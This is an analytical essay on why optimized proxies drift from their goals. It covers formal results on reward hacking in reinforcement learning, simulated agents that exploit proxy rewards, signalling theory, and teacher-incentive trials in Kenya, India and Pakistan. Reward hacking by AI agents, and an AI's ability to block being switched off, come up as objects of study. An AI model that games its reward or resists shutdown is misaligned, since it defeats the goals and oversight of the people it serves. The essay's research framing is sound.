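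- The omitted features matter enough for one of the balance conditions to hold.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the goal rises continuously with every feature, which a reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published their paper, called unjustified. As Neth points out, their proof about floors requires this only of the proxy and the cost. The proof therefore also covers a regulator who wants only *x* but rewards *y* because the two used to go together. Fully optimizing *y* then drives *x* to its floor.

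The model also attributes every change in the world to the agent. In practice, other people and events also affect the omitted features, and Neth acknowledges that an agent with too little control may never drive them to their minimum.

None of this shows when the goal will start to fall or how fast. It may fall from the first step or only after a very long rise, and a department might need a century to reach zero significance. Neth quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it would be foolish to rely on dying before the proxy fails. That is a fair warning, but a regulator who expects to replace the proxy in five years needs to know what will happen before then.

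Leaving a feature out of the proxy is a particularly harmful mistake. Suppose the proxy in Neth's example included beauty but gave it twice the correct weight, so that the agent maximized *x* + 2*y*. The agent would end at about (2.74, 3.74), where the goal is 6.47. The ideal loss would be 0.17, compared with 2.40 when the proxy omits beauty. Diminishing returns make omission so harmful, but they also limit the damage from a wrong weight, because the agent still has a reason to keep some of each feature.

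In other settings, however, small errors can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives the agent a small reward for reaching a state that is useful only as a means to the real goal. Reaching the real goal earns a much larger reward, but the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn a comparable reward again. The agent therefore maximizes its average reward by staying in the intermediate state and never pursuing the real goal. This proxy includes the real goal and rewards it generously, so a regulator can't rule out severe harm just by checking that the proxy leaves nothing out.

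### Reward functions that never disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy can be completely safe. They worked in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, and *J*(π) is the total reward it can expect. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

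*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

One function can represent the proxy and another the goal. If no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal, raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a separate reward for each room. In the initial version of the example, the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

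| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Choice that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

The first row shows that a proxy can leave out a room and still be unhackable. The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and never cleans the kitchen, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.4. The policies score 0.5 and 0.4 on the proxy, but their true values are 0.5 and 1.4.

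Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can vary its action probabilities freely, even within a narrow range, some change in its behaviour will raise the proxy and lower the goal, unless the proxy is constant or ranks every policy exactly as the goal does. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If the proxy's weights rank policies differently from the goal's, some small adjustment to the agent's behaviour will raise one sum and lower the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because small adjustments are still possible among them.

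For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues reached the more encouraging conclusion that every goal has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a minor oversight in this theorem, which needs policies that differ in more than one dimension. If the robot can only clean the attic, with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 1, any reward function must rank the three policies in ascending order, in descending order or as equal. Two non-constant reward functions therefore either agree completely or are exact opposites.

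The 2026 paper also extends the analysis to a regulator that has the right goal but an inaccurate model of how the world responds. If the regulator can vary its behaviour enough, the model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. Unlike the result about rewards, this one has no general exception for finite lists. This result gives the argument from limited prediction some of the formal support that the good regulator theorem could not provide.

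However, optimization may never find the policies that a proxy ranks wrongly. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition of hackability counts policies with low proxy scores and high true value. One example is a policy by which a dishwashing robot solves climate change, which it is very unlikely to discover while learning to wash dishes. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Elsewhere they write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim that these rewards cannot be safely optimized goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a proxy is not guaranteed to be safe.

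### Proxies that start out correlated

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered this standard too strict because hardly any real proxy could meet it. They started from the idea that people choose a proxy because it correlates with the goal in the behaviour they are used to seeing. They call a proxy *r*-correlated if it has a correlation of *r* > 0 with the goal across the situations and actions that arise under some base policy. It is hackable if a policy that maximizes it achieves less of the goal than the base policy did.

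In one example, the goal is to shorten commuting times and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the ramps onto the highway, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues. Neth's example shows the difference if we treat the starting state as the base policy. Maximizing happiness from (2, 2) leads to a state that is worse than the ideal by the goal's measure, so the proxy and the goal disagree in Skalse and colleagues' sense. But the final state is better than the start, so Laidlaw and colleagues, whose threshold corresponds to Neth's actual loss, would not count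 it as reward hacking.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much the goal improves. If we measure all gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in goal ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)*D*)) / *r*.

*D* is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. It is 0 if nothing changes, and it grows quickly if the agent often does things that used to be rare. The theorem does not apply if the agent does anything that the base policy never did.

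Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the agent drops the half of its old behaviour that scored worse on the proxy and does the rest twice as often. Then *D* is 1, and the goal is guaranteed to improve only if the proxy gains more than 0.6 standard deviations. If proxy scores follow a bell curve, the proxy gains about 0.8, so the goal gains at least 0.25. If the agent instead keeps only the 1% that scored highest on the proxy, *D* is 99 and the proxy would have to gain almost 6 standard deviations. It gains only about 2.7, so the goal is no longer guaranteed to improve.

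The goal might still improve in that second case. It would gain about 2.1 standard deviations if it also followed a bell curve and the usual linear relationship held. But the theorem covers the worst relationship between proxy and goal consistent with the correlation, and under heavy selection that worst case is very bad. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that for any *r* between 0 and 1, the agent could in some cases improve both proxy and goal, but the formula never guarantees a gain.

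They then trained agents in five simulated settings, with and without a penalty for departing from the base policy. The figures are median scores on the goal, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the most successful penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
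| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five cases, maximizing the proxy alone led to worse performance on the goal than the base policy, even though proxy and goal were correlated beforehand. This is strong evidence that an initial correlation does not protect a regulator. It doesn't show how often proxies fail, because earlier researchers had already studied the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations as examples of reward hacking. The last column shows that the same faulty proxies could improve performance on the goal when the agent stayed closer to familiar behaviour.

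### Which conclusions the theorems support

The theorem about floors gives the best formal support for the claim that a pressure "pushes the proxy away from the goal", as John and colleagues put it. Its proof applies at every step, because whenever an omitted feature is above its floor, the agent can raise the proxy by giving up a little of that feature. In a world with real trade-offs, this explains precisely where the pressure comes from.

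None of the theorems proves that the correlation between proxy and goal erodes. The resource model follows one agent along one path, so it has no population in which to calculate a correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues observed the correlation break down in their simulations, but their theorem assumes an initial correlation and gives a limit on the damage.

The theorems show that the goal declines if Actual Balance and the other assumptions hold. With Minimal Balance alone, they show only that the proxy will miss the ideal. Skalse and colleagues' result is weaker still, since it shows that a harmful change is possible but not that any agent will make it.

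The claim that failure is unavoidable does not follow. In the example with the goal *x* + 2*y*, fully optimizing an imperfect proxy leads to the best possible state. Where failure does follow, it depends on a fixed proxy and an agent that never stops optimizing, and a regulator may be able to change both.

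## What keeps a proxy tied to its goal

Counterforces differ a lot in how much the regulator has to know about its goal, and some work even if it knows nothing. A regulator has to notice that a proxy is failing before it can replace it or stop in time, which is hard if it cannot fully observe its goal, as the argument assumes. If every remedy needed information the regulator lacks, the proviso in Proposition C (that proxy and goal diverge *unless* something offsets the pressure) would matter very little.

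### Signals that agents cannot fake

Biologists call a signal an index if an animal cannot produce it without having the quality it indicates. A human equivalent is lifting 100 kilograms in front of a judge, which nobody can do without the necessary strength. The judge can use the lift to measure strength without knowing how muscles work. The argument's third premise fails for an index, because nobody can score high without meeting the goal.

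It is hard to be sure that a proxy can't be raised without achieving its goal. Many female birds and fish prefer males with more red, orange or yellow colouring, which comes from pigments called carotenoids. One explanation is that these pigments are causally linked to the male's metabolism, so brighter colouring indicates better health. John and colleagues describe two ways males get around this link. Some male fish make other red pigments, which may take fewer resources to make. Some male birds, including tanagers, have feather structures that make the same amount of carotenoid look brighter.

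The link between health and pigment may be as strong as ever in these birds, but the link between pigment and colour has loosened, and females see only the colour. Suppose one male has 8 units of pigment and ordinary feathers, while another has 6 units and feathers that amplify colour by half. The second male looks brighter, at 9 against 8, so a female choosing by colour picks the less healthy mate. If both males had amplifying feathers, they would score 12 and 9, and she would pick the healthier one.

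The feather structures therefore show that males can do better on the proxy without being better mates, but not how often females end up with worse mates as a result. That depends on how much males differ in their feathers and on whether sickly males find such feathers harder to grow.

As long as an index stays tied to the goal, the regulator needs no information about the goal beyond the signal itself. Choosing an index is harder and raises the problem of prediction again, because the designer has to know every way of producing the signal, including ways nobody has tried yet.

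### When faking takes more than honesty

A proxy can also work when anyone could fake it, if faking is harder for those who lack the quality. The economist Michael Spence published the best-known example in 1973. In it, some workers produce 1 unit of output and others produce 2. Employers cannot tell them apart when hiring, but can see how much schooling each has had. The schooling teaches nothing useful. The combined effort and expense of each unit of schooling is 1 for a less productive worker and 0.5 for a more productive one.

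Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

| Worker | Result without schooling | Result with 1.5 units | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | No schooling |
| More productive | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 | Schooling |

Schooling sorts the workers perfectly even though it adds nothing to output. So an action that improves only the proxy does not always make the proxy less reliable, and whether it does depends on who finds the action easy.

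The same sorting happens at any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1, the less productive workers would also get the schooling, and above 2 nobody would. If private tutors make schooling easier for the less productive workers, so that each unit costs them *k* instead of 1, the threshold has to be higher than 1/*k* to deter them. It still has to be lower than 2 for the more productive workers to get the schooling.

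| Cost per unit to the less productive | Thresholds that separate the groups | Cost to the more productive at the lowest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 to 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.67 to 2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | None | – |

As tutoring improves, employers can still sort workers perfectly by raising the threshold, but the more productive workers have to spend more and more to prove themselves. Once the cost falls to 0.5, no threshold can separate them from the less productive workers. The correlation between schooling and productivity stays perfect until that point, so the rising threshold is the only warning sign.

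Employers do need some information about the goal to find a workable threshold, but they can get it after hiring, and they need it only for the group as a whole. If the workers they pay 2 produce less than 2 on average, the threshold is too low.

### Why cost alone does not keep signals honest

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a related idea, the handicap principle, in 1975. He argued that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden, and that any signal must burden the signaller to be reliable. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) call on biologists to abandon the idea. They argue that the burdens honest signallers actually bear are neither sufficient nor necessary for honesty, and that differences in how much signallers benefit can also keep signals honest, as can differences in how much signalling burdens them.

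Spence's workers illustrate all three points. When schooling costs both groups 0.5 per unit, it is still costly but no longer informative, so cost is not sufficient. If schooling cost the more productive workers nothing and the others 1 per unit, a threshold of 1.5 would separate the groups at no cost to anyone, so cost is not necessary. For the third point, suppose schooling costs everybody 1 per unit, but employers soon dismiss workers who disappoint them. The better job might then be worth an extra 2 to a productive worker and only an extra 1 to an unproductive one, so again only the productive workers would meet a threshold of 1.5.

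Most biologists accepted the handicap principle after Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that he took to confirm it. Penn and Számadó object that his model depends on the same increase in display harming low-quality males more than high-quality males. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) conclude that signals are honest "not because they are costly (handicaps), but because cheating (deception) is ...". They add that decades of experiments have produced no unambiguous evidence for the handicap principle, and that studies of the peacock's train, one of its best-known examples, have failed to support its predictions.

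This dispute is partly about what "handicap hypothesis" means. *The balance model of honest sexual signaling* (Fromhage, 2022) describes it as the claim that signals impose survival costs that high-quality individuals can bear more easily. That version already includes the difference in cost, and John and colleagues describe costly signalling in much the same way. Penn and Számadó deny that they are quibbling over words, and the distinction does matter to anyone designing a proxy. Someone who believed Zahavi's original version might try to improve an exam by making it more gruelling for everyone. In Spence's example, raising the cost from 0.5 to 0.6 for both groups would waste more effort without separating them.

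A better approach is to make cheating less worthwhile, for example by punishing it. Hanoi could have fined people who farmed rats. To enforce the fine, inspectors would have needed to know where tails came from, but not how many rats were in the sewers. This remedy therefore requires information about agents' methods rather than about the goal.

Számadó and colleagues argue that index signals depend on trade-offs too. The red birds and fish suggest that a signal that looks impossible to fake may just be one that no agent has yet found a worthwhile way to fake.

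### Selection on the regulator

A firm that rewards its staff on a bad measure loses money, and if it loses enough, it goes bankrupt. Females that choose mates based on deceptive signals tend to leave fewer healthy offspring. In both cases, selection removes a bad measure by removing whoever relies on it, and nobody has to understand what was wrong with it.

John and colleagues argue that this pressure can pass down through an organization in what they call a proxy cascade. In their example, management judges a sales department by its revenue, and the department judges its staff by how many phone calls they make. Suppose a salesperson makes 40 calls a day and sells something in 5% of them, for 2 sales. By cutting conversations short, the same person could make 80 calls but sell something in only 2% of them, for 1.6 sales. The head of the department could see revenue fall and would have a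 reason to change the measure.

The cascade works because each level's proxy is the goal of the level below, so somebody already records it. The department head doesn't need to know what makes the firm profitable. But a false number at one level misdirects everyone below it. If the department inflates its revenue with an accounting trick, the head has no reason to worry about short calls. Management then has to discover the trick, and it has a reason to because the market judges the firm by its profits.

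Selection is a crude check, however, because it acts only on the harm a measure does to survival. Suppose half of an industry uses good measures and grows by 5% a year, while the other half uses slightly worse ones and grows by 4%. After 70 years, the better half would be only about twice as large as the other. If the worse measures cut growth to −5% instead, the same gap would open in seven years. Selection therefore removes disastrous measures quickly, but mildly harmful ones can persist for longer than most firms exist.

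Keeping a proxy tied to its goal also requires regulators to compete. John and colleagues illustrate what happens without competition with a story, which they call apocryphal, about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made millions of flimsy ones, and when they rewarded it for weight, it made a single gigantic nail. The story isn't evidence, but customers who could buy nails elsewhere would presumably have stopped both practices.

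Competition can even keep a bad measure in use, because a regulator that changes course first can lose out, even if all of them would gain by changing together. Ronald Fisher noted in 1930 that a peahen who prefers small tails will have sons that other peahens reject. Once the preference for large tails is common, a peahen who ignores tails can therefore leave fewer descendants, even if tails reveal nothing about health. John and colleagues compare this with Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation on its own. No other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy.

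### What disciplines the top level

The cascade keeps lower measures in line with whatever decides survival at the top. Under natural selection, genes that leave more copies become more common, and leaving copies is not a proxy for any further goal.

Markets select firms for profit, but most people want an economy to make them better off, and profit is only a proxy for that. In the standard economic account it is quite a good one, because a firm can make money only by selling people something they would rather have than the money it costs. According to John and colleagues, the proxy can fail because some costs fall on third parties, as with pollution, and because advertising may change what people want instead of helping them get it. In those cases, even a firm whose internal measures track profit perfectly will be efficient at making money in ways that don't make people better off.

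Governments can correct the first failure with a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm. Suppose a factory earns a profit of 10 and does 15 units of damage to its neighbours. A tax of 15 would make production unprofitable. The government's estimate of the damage doesn't have to be exact, since any estimate above 10 would have the same effect, but an estimate of 8 would leave the factory running at a profit of 2. So this remedy needs a rough measurement of the harm that profit leaves out, which is information about the goal.

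The government also needs a reason to set the tax well. In a democracy, voters provide one, but John and colleagues list votes as a proxy for good government, and politicians can win votes with promises they don't intend to keep. Adding another level doesn't remove the problem, but it helps if the new level is harder to deceive than the old one.

### Replacing the proxy

Regulators can respond to a corrupted measure by raising the standard, changing the measure or adding another. Agents then look for ways around the new rule, and regulators respond again. McCoy and Haig called this cycle the proxy treadmill.

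Their main example is the hormone that primate and horse embryos use to signal to their mothers. As John and colleagues summarize it, mothers originally used luteinizing hormone in early pregnancy as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos then evolved chorionic gonadotropin, which mimics that hormone, and so improved their own chances of survival. Mothers came to require more of the signal and embryos to produce more, until embryos were making what one physiologist called "heroic" amounts. Some mutations also made the hormone last longer in the mother's blood, which raises its concentration without extra production, much as the tanagers' feathers get more colour from the same pigment.

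Biologists inferred these rounds from traces in the genomes of living species, but they can't tell from those traces alone whether the signal is still useful. If weak embryos find it much harder than strong ones to produce very large amounts of the hormone, mothers may still be able to sort embryos by using a higher threshold, as Spence's employers can with applicants. But mothers learn nothing from the extra hormone if weak embryos can produce it as easily as strong ones.

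John and colleagues expect the treadmill to make signals unstable, larger and more elaborate, and they see the same pattern in academic metrics and in regulations that get longer with every loophole. But they also describe proxies that inflate and then settle at a less informative level, as school grades have, and others that remain informative as they inflate. The treadmill can also leave the regulator better off even if it never stops. Drug companies found ways around one set of rules after another in the twentieth century, yet medicines are much safer than when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

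How much the regulator has to know about the goal depends on how it responds. It can raise the standard without any such knowledge, and if it rewards the top tenth of scores, the standard rises automatically as scores do. This deals with inflation but not with erosion, since the top tenth may be those who cheat best.

Changing the measure can also require little information. Suppose a new measure has a correlation of 0.7 with the goal and loses 0.1 for each year that rewards depend on it. A regulator who keeps it for seven years gets an average correlation of 0.4. One who switches to a new measure every two years gets 0.65, and can do so on a fixed schedule without checking whether the current measure has failed. However, somebody must have compared each new measure with the goal at least once to know that it starts at 0.7. The regulator also needs a supply of new measures that agents have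 not already learned to exploit, and an old trick may work on a new measure.

Regulators can also keep a bad proxy because a better one would take too many resources. Számadó and colleagues say that animal signals can persist even when they are not honest on average. A proxy's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works.

### Tracking the most and least sensitive features

The theorems about omitted features assumed that the proxy stays fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed a way of changing it. Neth discusses this method as one of several possible remedies. The regulator first works out the sensitivity of each feature, meaning how much the goal gains per unit of resources spent on that feature:

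sensitivity of *i* = (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ).

The proxy then consists of only the most and least sensitive features. The agent optimizes this proxy and leaves the other features alone. The regulator then recalculates the sensitivities and picks a new pair.

In the example of the website with four features and 100 units of attention, the goal is the sum of the features, and the attention they require is the sum of their squares. The sensitivity of a feature with value *s* is therefore 1/(2*s*), so the smallest feature is the most sensitive. Suppose the site starts with far too little revenue and a lot of community wellbeing.

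| Features in the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Revenue and wellbeing | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Diversity and wellbeing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Using three incomplete proxies one after another brings the site to its best possible state. Without the restriction, fully optimizing any one of them would have reduced the other features to their lowest possible values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the method converges on the best state in general if their compactness condition holds.

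Neth objects that it assumes away the reason for using a proxy. The regulator has to measure every feature, since any of them may have to go into the proxy next. It also has to know how much each feature contributes to the goal, and to hold the omitted features constant even though it may be unable to observe them. A regulator that could do all this could probably pursue the goal directly. It only needs to know which features are the most and least sensitive, not the exact figures, but even that is far more than Hanoi or a peahen could know.

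### Stopping when things get worse

Neth more modestly suggests "chill optimization", which means choosing the best proxy available, pursuing it until the goal starts to decline, and then stopping to look for a better one. The regulator only has to know whether things are getting better or worse.

The first premise does not rule this out. Officials in Hanoi could not count the rats in the sewers, but John and colleagues report that the underground population seemed unaffected even as people brought in more and more carcasses. That rough impression would have been enough to justify suspending the bounty.

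Stopping does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because the goal may decline from the first step. It also works badly if news of the decline arrives late. In Neth's example, an agent starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, and raises the goal from 6 to 6.58 by using up the spare resources. Suppose it then gives up half a unit of beauty each month to gain more happiness.

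| Months after resources run out | Happiness | Beauty | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 1 | 3.84 | 2.5 | 6.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.10 | 1.5 | 5.60 |
| 4 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |

A regulator who notices the first decline as soon as it happens stops at 6.34, still a clear gain. One who learns of it three months late stops at 5.17, a worse result than not starting. When effects are delayed, a regulator might therefore want the agent to move slowly, so that less can go wrong before the regulator notices.

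Neth also raises the problem of knowing why the goal declined. A natural disaster could make things worse while the proxy is doing some good, and a regulator who then stopped using the proxy would lose that benefit. An economic boom could likewise hide harm done by the proxy. A partial solution would be to apply the proxy in some districts and not in others, so that the disaster or boom affects both groups. Somebody would have to compare how the two groups are doing, but a small sample might be enough.

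Regulators may also be unable to stop using a failing measure. Neth mentions legal and institutional reasons for continuing. With AI systems, stopping is possible only if the systems let people switch them off.

### Which conditions a regulator can break

The counterforces can now be sorted by what the regulator has to know and by what happens to the conditions for failure.

| Counterforce | What the regulator must know about the goal | Effect on the conditions |
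|---|---|---|
| Index signal | Nothing while the tie holds | Removes proxy-only routes |
| Faking costs more than honesty | Average results, possibly late | Makes proxy-only routes unattractive to those who would mislead |
| Selection on regulators | Nothing | Moves the problem up a level |
| Higher standards | Nothing | Offsets inflation only |
| New proxies | An initial comparison with the goal | Postpones the problem |
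| Most and least sensitive features | Nearly everything | Removes the fixed proxy |
| Stopping | The direction of change | Removes the pressure |

A regulator can make only the second and third premises false. It can end or weaken the feedback, as economists recommend for measures that are easy to distort, and it can sometimes block the easy ways to improve the proxy without serving the goal, or make them harder for the agents who would misuse them. The argument's conclusion does not follow while these remedies work, though they can fail later if agents find a new route.

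The first premise is harder to avoid, because selection and cascades rely on another measure further up, and replacement relies on someone having examined the goal earlier. But people elsewhere in the system often have the information a regulator lacks, even though they have no say over the proxy. Parents may notice that their children cannot read even if the ministry sees only test scores, and a teacher knows more about a class than either. John and colleagues suggest that people who care about an organization's purpose may be more alert to new ways in which its measures could fail.

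## How often proxies fail in practice

Read as an empirical generalization, the claim is that proxies usually get worse once regulators reward them. John and colleagues' main evidence is a table of two dozen cases, but because of how they compiled it, the table cannot show how often this happens.

### A list with no denominator

John and colleagues included a case only if they or someone else had described it as a failure, and their table doesn't list measures that kept working.

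The 24-row table is almost no evidence of how often proxies fail. Suppose regulators around the world use 10,000 proxies. If 1% of them fail, the 100 failures are more than enough to fill the table, and it would look the same if 90% failed. The table does show that people have reported the same pattern in very different systems, some with no human agents, which is what John and colleagues mainly needed it for.

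The rows are also hard to count. Education is one row, although schools use thousands of tests, some with serious consequences and some with none. Some rows don't rest on a measurement of the goal. John and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had explicitly explored proxy failure in democratic elections, but they include politics because vote buying and insincere promises fit the pattern. At least one critic denies that the marsupial race to the teat is a failure.

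Better evidence would come from studies that chose a proxy before anyone knew how it would turn out, and then measured the goal in some other way. Randomized trials choose the proxy in advance. Researchers can often measure the goal too, even when regulators cannot, because they can study a hundred schools while a ministry would have to cover all of them.

### A Kenyan trial: higher scores, little sign of more learning

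*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied 100 primary schools in western Kenya that scored below the district average. For two years, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of them, chosen at random. The prizes ranged from bed linen to a suit and were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary. The charity awarded them by school, based on how pupils in grades 4 to 8 did in the district exams, and 24 of the 50 schools won.

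The charity designed its scoring to prevent gaming. To discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out, it counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave very low scores to those who missed the exam. It ignored pupils who enrolled later, so schools could not raise their scores by recruiting good ones.

By the second year, the prize schools scored 0.22 standard deviations higher than the others on the prize formula. (A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to the 54th percentile.) About two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Those who sat it averaged 38 points, while a pupil who stayed away counted as about 13, so each extra candidate was worth about 25 points to the school. The share of pupils taking the exam rose by 7 percentage points, which raised the school average by

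0.07 × 25 ≈ 1.8 points,

or 0.14 standard deviations. The rule against neglecting weak pupils had created an easy way to raise the score. It involved no cheating, and the extra candidates may even have benefited, but the dropout rate did not change, so the schools were not keeping more children in education.

The remaining third came from better results among those who sat the exam. To find out whether these pupils had learned more, the researchers used a separate exam, which the charity wrote and which didn't affect the prizes. In the second year, most of its questions were not multiple choice. After adjustment for earlier scores, the prize schools scored 0.14 higher on the district exam and 0.02 lower on the separate one. The second figure has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so a small gain in learning is possible but a gain of 0.2 is unlikely.

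Teachers' behavior is consistent with this. They held more exam preparation sessions but were absent as often as before, about one day in five. Three-quarters of the prize-school teachers interviewed said they had assigned more homework, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils at other schools. When the prizes ended, the prize schools' advantage on the formula disappeared.

The trial shows inflation, since a given prize score came to reflect less learning. It also suggests erosion, because ranking all 100 schools by the formula would have placed the prize schools too high. But Glewwe and colleagues did not report how the correlation changed, and the difference between the effects on the two exams was not statistically significant. They found no goal decline, since pupils in the prize schools did no worse on the broader measures, as one would expect if the extra preparation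 sessions had not replaced ordinary teaching.

### An Indian trial: gains in subjects nobody rewarded

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, found a much more favourable result in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Their sample was representative of the state's rural government primary schools. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for their own pupils' progress; in another 100, teachers shared a bonus for the whole school's progress; and 100 schools had no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of annual salary.

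Teachers earned bonuses only for pupils' progress in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.17 in Telugu. They were also ahead in two subjects that carried no bonus, by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with and without rewards | 50 and 50 | 200 and 100 |
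| Form of reward | Prizes for the best and most improved schools | Cash for each percentage point of improvement |
| Effect on what was rewarded, year 2 | +0.22 on the prize formula | +0.27 in mathematics, +0.17 in language |
| Effect on what was not rewarded, year 2 | −0.02 on a separate exam | +0.11 in science, +0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | No clear change | No clear change |

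If teachers had shifted effort to the rewarded subjects, pupils should have done worse in the unrewarded ones, just as the translator's bonus for one task drew time away from the other. Muralidharan and Sundararaman instead found gains in the unrewarded subjects, science and social studies, and attributed them mainly to language. Pupils' improvement in Telugu and mathematics accounted for most of the gains. Teachers had apparently done nothing special in science and social studies, but children who read better could learn more in those subjects.

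The researchers also looked for signs of drilling in the rewarded tests. The bonus schools did better on both new questions and ones from earlier tests, on both open and multiple-choice questions, and on "conceptual" questions, which tested a familiar skill in an unfamiliar form. Two cases of cheating turned up in the second year, and the researchers excluded them.

As far as the researchers could tell, the goal rose along with the proxy, so this is evidence of neither erosion nor goal decline. Glewwe and colleagues were more cautious about an earlier version of the Indian results. Some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique might have carried over to them and to other subjects.

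### Why the two trials might differ

One explanation is that Indian teachers had a lot of unused time. About a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. Economic models predict that even a poor measure can help when people would otherwise do little. But teachers in the Kenyan schools were absent almost as often, so unused time cannot be the whole explanation. Neither scheme increased teacher attendance, and the Indian gains seem to have come from better or harder work by teachers who were already showing up.

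Individual bonuses may have helped. The Kenyan prizes went only to whole schools, and in India the individual scheme raised scores by 0.28 after two years, compared with 0.15 for the group scheme. In the first year, however, the Indian group scheme did almost as well as the individual one.

The tests differed as well. Kenya's district exams were almost all multiple-choice and closely followed a national format that teachers knew. In India, a private testing firm wrote the questions. Most required pupils to answer in their own words or figures, and about 30% were conceptual. Outside teams of five ran the exams, checked who was sitting them and had them marked centrally the same day. Drilling a format would have helped less in India. I suspect this matters more than the size of the bonus, though neither trial varied the test on its own.

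The researchers also measured the goal differently in Kenya and India. The Kenyan comparison used exams in the same subjects but different formats, which can reveal gains from exam technique. The main Indian comparison used tests in other subjects with largely the same format, which can reveal neglect of other lessons. A scheme could pass one check and fail the other. In the first year of the Kenyan trial, when the separate exam was also multiple-choice, the effects on the two exams were equally small.

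### Other evidence from schools

Results elsewhere are just as mixed. Glewwe and colleagues cite Daniel Koretz's estimate that a scheme in Kentucky raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by much less on another test. The gap is larger than in Kenya and is again a sign of inflated scores rather than of pupils learning less. They also cite Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who estimated that 4% to 5% of Chicago elementary teachers helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after the tests became high-stakes.

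Sometimes the reward does not change the proxy. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on pupils' results. Such cases would be missing from both a list of proxy failures and a list of successes.

The clearest sign of damage comes from a trial in 230 schools in Pakistan, in which Andrabi and Brown (2022) compared two kinds of performance pay. A teacher's pay rise depended on pupils' test scores under one scheme and on a manager's judgement under the other. Both schemes raised test scores by similar amounts, but pupils did worse on other outcomes under test-based pay than under judgement-based pay. The quality of teaching also fell under test-based pay, and classroom observers saw more exam preparation and harsher discipline.

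This is goal decline if the comparison is with the other pay scheme. A manager's opinion is also a proxy, and a teacher could try to flatter the manager instead of teaching well. The manager's opinion seems to have worked better because a manager can notice many things that a test leaves out, and a teacher cannot easily tell which of them will count.

### England's four-hour target

From the early 2000s, the British government required English hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The share of patients dealt with in time was a proxy for prompt and effective care, and managers' careers could depend on that figure.

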